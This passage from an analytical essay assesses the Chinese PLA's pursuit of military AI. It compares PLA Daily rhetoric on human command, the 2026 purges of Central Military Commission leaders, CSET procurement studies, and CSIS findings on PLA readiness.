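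The newspaper's writers affirm the commander's authority more often mainly because they write about AI more often. Its AI coverage grew 2.6-fold, from 967 articles to 2,513. If all the articles that affirm the commander's authority are among those on AI, their share rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the affirmation became only slightly more common among these. Lim is right that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced it.

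The counts also depend on keywords. Lim searched for AI terms near phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop", and nobody classified the articles by hand. An author explaining how humans might be moved out of the loop could use the same phrase as one who insists on keeping them in it. Lim accepts that the counts measure how often the newspaper uses a certain framing, not what each article means.

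He treats the assurance as evidence of "institutional commitment", since nothing appears in the PLA Daily without authorization, and he does not claim to know what officers privately believe. This reading is reasonable, because eight years of repetition in the Commission's own newspaper are stronger evidence than a sentence that one drafting team put into a textbook. But the commitment is narrower than it sounds, because the same newspaper's writers accept that commanders may give machines limited autonomy as long as the commanders can step in.

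Lim's larger argument is about who those commanders are. The PLA was running out of experienced commanders while insisting that they are irreplaceable. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. With their removal, five of the six members Xi had appointed to the Commission in 2022 were gone. When Lim wrote in August, the only members left were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

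He thinks the purges and the turn to AI both reflect Xi's distrust of his commanders, and that Xi hopes machines will make up for their shortcomings. Kania had already suggested in 2017 that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around its personnel problems. Wang and colleagues think the PLA could use advanced AI to help with what it calls the "five incapables", tasks its officers struggle with, such as judging a situation or making operational decisions for themselves.

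Even so, the link to the purges is speculative. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, more than eight years before Zhang and Liu fell, so their removal can't explain why he wanted it. If Xi purged generals for disloyalty or corruption, he may still have thought them competent, and would then not need AI to make up for their incompetence. Counts of newspaper articles can't show what he hopes for. If Lim is right, the PLA's requests to suppliers should show some sign that it is trying to buy AI for senior commanders and their staffs in particular.

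## Do the writings match what the Chinese military buys and can do?

The PLA has asked suppliers for the kind of AI that Lim's argument would predict. At least one request for proposal (a public notice in which a PLA unit asks suppliers to bid) was for software to help campaign-level commanders plan their response to "major international and domestic events". Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found it among more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They did not count the requests by task, so it is unclear whether the PLA cares more about helping commanders than about, say, finding submarines. All the requests also predate the fall of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli.

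A PLA unit that publishes a procurement notice probably means to spend money, so the notice is better evidence than a newspaper article of what the PLA wants. But the PLA may never have bought the software it requested, and if it did, officers may not use it.

### From articles to contracts

CSET wrote in October 2021 that it was studying PLA purchases because most analyses of military AI were about what states hoped to do, and the PLA in particular talks freely about wanting AI but says little about what its systems can do. The written sources have become worse since then. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, argues that authoritative PLA texts are growing scarce and out of date, and that recent articles are too vague or too full of jargon to show how the PLA would use AI in a war. In February 2025 the Chinese government also tightened its rules on what people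 may post online about weapons tests, exercises and the abilities of military units.

The 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning* is now mainly of historical interest. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* consists of 343 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA and state-owned defense companies awarded between April and November 2020. Autonomous vehicles accounted for the most contracts. *Harnessed Lightning* estimated that the PLA spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI, about as much as the US military, according to Army Technology's *The role of AI in the People’s Liberation Army*. It also reported "extraordinary progress" in procuring AI, according to The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat*. It is harder to establish from contracts whether the PLA has made progress in using AI.

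McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied a much larger sample of 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, mainly to find out who sells AI to the PLA. Research institutions and state-owned companies with long military ties won the most contracts, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates with 92 and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation with 90. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that report no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. Some probably have state ties that they do not advertise. The 243 companies' contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with about $747,000 for the state-owned companies.

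The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million, or roughly $270 million a year. That is about a thousandth of China's official defense budget, which was $277 billion for 2026 (Ma, 2026, *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*). It is also far below the 2021 estimate, but the PLA is unlikely to have cut its AI spending by that much. The 2021 figure was an estimate of all spending, while the later one leaves out classified contracts, contracts without a published price and a batch of missing notices from early 2023. Any total depends largely on what analysts assume about the contracts they can't see.

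The PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16. The total value rose by only 12.5 percent, so the PLA was signing more contracts but not bigger ones. This looks more like continued experimenting than a move to bulk buying. However, a firm that does well on a public contract can get further work by invitation, without a public notice, so the most successful projects may drop out of the record.

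### What the PLA asked for

The 2026 study covers the same two years but uses the requests, which describe the product in more detail than award notices do. Probasco and colleagues used a language model to help pick out the AI-related requests and to translate them, then read a large subset and checked the original Chinese. They found no major weapons systems among the requests. Most budgets were small, and many units wanted the work finished within three to six months of signing, so the researchers think many of these projects were trials.

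Some of the requests may not involve AI. The researchers counted data collection and storage as AI-related and included doubtful cases. In requests about tracking satellites, for example, they often could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics.

In subject matter, the requests match the writings fairly well:

- **Targets.** PLA authors write a great deal about the kill chain, and many requests were for software to find, identify and track targets. A few were for assessing the damage after a strike.
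- **The navy.** The 2020 edition calls for "intelligentized equipment" at sea. Units asked for AI to recognize submarines from sonar data and to help torpedoes home in on them.
- **Swarms.** One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Wang and colleagues had found only conceptual discussion of such coordination in PLA publications.
- **Political control.** The textbook's new section on political work is about managing people, and some requests were for tools to watch them. One unit wanted to search phones and payment records for signs of gambling. The targets may have been soldiers, but the notice does not make this clear.

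The requests are more modest than the boldest PLA Daily articles. The decision-support tools requested would collect news and social media posts, display events on maps, predict unrest and help allocate resources. Probasco and colleagues describe none that would replace the commander, so the PLA's purchasing is consistent with its newspaper's official line on human command.

### Is the PLA "delivering"?

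The same three researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, reached a stronger conclusion a month later in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article for Foreign Affairs. They argue that China uses many cheap, short projects to try out existing AI instead of waiting for breakthroughs, and that it draws on civilian companies and expects the small improvements to add up. They admit that Chinese state media may exaggerate, but write that "our analysis shows that the PLA is delivering".

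The examples that follow are weaker than that, since the PLA "is developing" drone swarms and "asking" manufacturers and researchers to build robots. In February the three had written that the requests do not show whether any proposal led to a workable system that the PLA adopted, and that they had no information on how well the systems perform. They do not say what they had learned since. The notices support "delivering" if it means that the PLA is backing its announced policy with real projects, but not if it means that troops have the systems.

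Bresnick sounded more doubtful in 2024, when he surveyed Chinese experts' complaints about data, testing and trust. He still seems concerned about data. The Foreign Affairs article says that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of the data sets it needs, such as classified images of military platforms and the electromagnetic signatures of radars. The article adds that training drone operators and keeping drones from destroying others on their own side matter as much as the drones' technical abilities.

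The experts Bresnick surveyed distrusted the software, whereas the concern in the 2026 article is that the PLA will rely on it too heavily because its leaders distrust their own officers. Both may be right, since engineers who know a system's faults may distrust it while generals who want a quick answer rely on it.

For the most part, the two studies answer different questions. Bresnick looked for obstacles in 2024, so he was bound to find some. A purchasing notice lists what a unit wants, and its writer has no reason to explain why the project might fail. Some notices support Bresnick's findings. Units asked for storage and computing power to build basic records of the ocean, and Beijing Jiao Tong University won a contract to develop a module for analyzing uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, along with an environment for verifying it. The PLA was apparently paying for work on the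 data and testing problems that its experts had complained about.

### From request to exercise

The public evidence on the planning software for campaign commanders, for example, covers only an early stage. Before the software could affect a war, a supplier would have to win the contract and deliver a working product, and officers would have to train with it and use it in exercises.

| Step | What could confirm it | What is public about the planning software |
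|---|---|---|
| Request | The unit's notice | Probasco and colleagues quote it without a date, unit or budget, and the notice is no longer online |
| Contract | An award notice | Similar awards, none linked to this request |
| Delivery | Acceptance or payment records | No record in either CSET study |
| Training | Military newspapers, suppliers' advertising | Only claims about other products |
| Use in exercises | Military media, foreign forces nearby | No report that identifies it |

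Several contracts could have grown out of the request, though possibly none did. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won one for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". Northwestern Polytechnical University won a contract worth nearly $167,000 in January 2024 to develop an "intelligent decision control system" that combines humans and machines. The Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, which advertises products to assist military decisions, won $5.1 million for a big-data system. The Chinese titles of the first and third contracts begin with 某 ("a certain"), a common way to avoid naming the system.

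Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give the odds that a request leads to an award either. A unit may announce that it intends to buy something and later invite bids for it, and both notices count as requests. Some award notices are also missing, and the PLA does not publish all of them.

If the unit set one of the common deadlines, the work was due long ago, but that doesn't show that the supplier delivered it. The best public evidence on training is an advertising claim by Beijing Magicode, which won three contracts, that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations for training and war games. The Foreign Affairs article also says that Chinese officers and soldiers are using AI to simulate battlefields, but it gives no source.

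Drones are much easier to follow than planning software, which runs on computers inside a headquarters, where passing ships and aircraft cannot observe it. McFaul and colleagues report that Sichuan Tengden, a company founded in 2016, sold its TB-001 drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Outsiders can confirm both the buyer and the use. In *Learning Without Bleeding*, Lee and Bondar (2026) trace how the PLA has carried lessons from the drone war in Ukraine into its training, purchases and force structure.

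### How ready is the PLA to fight?

Even a good report from an exercise would leave doubts about the software. According to Ma, PLA exercises are often scripted or too easy, and some training is falsified. He was summarizing *Peace Disease*, a November 2026 CSIS report by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman. They interviewed military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly at sea, in the air or on land. Most did not want to be named. The report also uses written sources, including Chinese scholars' complaints about poor training.

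The authors expect the PLA to struggle with joint operations in a major war. Its reforms of the past decade, including standing joint commands, should help, but officers would also have to change how they command and cooperate, which takes longer. Command is another weakness because the PLA divides authority between a military commander and a political commissar, who might disagree or slow each other down in combat. The authors also expect the PLA to have difficulty with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding, striking and assessing targets it had not planned for.

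They say less about AI. China is devoting significant resources to it, but they think equipment and technology do not translate directly into military effectiveness.

The PLA's weaknesses in this report closely resemble the list of things it wants to buy. Jones and colleagues call submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy, and the PLA published many requests for technology to detect things underwater. It also wants AI to track moving targets, which it has trouble with, and software to help its weak commanders. Many requests in one area may therefore mean that the PLA is bad at it. The requests also suggest that some people in the PLA know about these problems and have money to spend on them.

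The CSIS report also has limits. Its authors chose to focus on weaknesses because they thought most studies dwelt on strengths, so a long list of weaknesses was to be expected. Its interviewees meet the PLA in peacetime, when Chinese crews may be under orders to hold back. Foreign pilots can judge how Chinese pilots fly, but they know much less about how Chinese headquarters make decisions.

The Pentagon can draw on secret intelligence for its annual reports to Congress on China's military, but Probasco and colleagues use the 2022 and 2024 reports mainly for their descriptions of how the PLA intends to fight. The 2024 report describes a "core operational concept" in which the PLA would use AI to help find and strike weak points in an enemy's military systems. This fits the requests for targeting software, but it isn't evidence that the software works.

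### How much could secrecy hide?

The doubters' best point is that requesting a system is not the same as fielding it. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul reasonably answer that rapid prototyping will teach the PLA something even when a system fails. But the PLA can learn from failures only if people report them. Jones and colleagues list falsified evaluations and proficiency reports among the PLA's problems, and Ma mentions a culture in which one mistake can end a career. An officer in such a force has good reason to call every trial a success, so the PLA could buy a lot of bad software before anyone reported that it didn't work.

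The best objection on the other side is that secrecy may hide what the PLA has. McFaul and colleagues say that their data almost certainly understate what the PLA buys, and it would be especially unlikely to advertise a working system for choosing targets. The lack of public evidence beyond the contract stage therefore proves little either way, as does the absence of some applications from PLA publications.

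*The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) avoids this problem by pointing to preparations that outsiders can see. China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious armored vehicles, hardened dozens of air bases and rapidly expanded its missile forces. These preparations are a good reason to take its military seriously, but they reveal little about AI, because planning software can be installed without any visible construction.

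Analysts also have a poor record of predicting how well armies fight. RAND (2025) calls the results of efforts to judge the PLA from its doctrine, training and exercises "mixed at best", and notes that many experts greatly overestimated Russia before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia's stock of advanced weapons had impressed them. A long list of AI projects could likewise lead analysts to overestimate the PLA.

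The purges make prediction harder still. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) argues that they will probably hinder the Central Military Commission and the theater commands in leading large joint operations, but will hardly affect how well line units fight. If so, the purges do the most damage in the headquarters that would use decision-support software. The PLA would then have more reason to want this software but fewer experienced people to notice when it is wrong.

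Some American officials say that the PLA has already moved beyond trials. *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence Committees, told a defense forum in early December 2026 that China was building its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American system that connects sensors and weapons. He said that over the past year the PLA had been integrating AI into it "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". Rounds may have seen classified evidence, so his statement deserves more weight than a newspaper article about intelligentization. But outsiders can't check it, and American officials who want money for similar systems have a reason to say such things. If he is right, the foreign crews CSIS interviewed should be among the first to notice, because the PLA would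 find and track their ships and aircraft faster than before.
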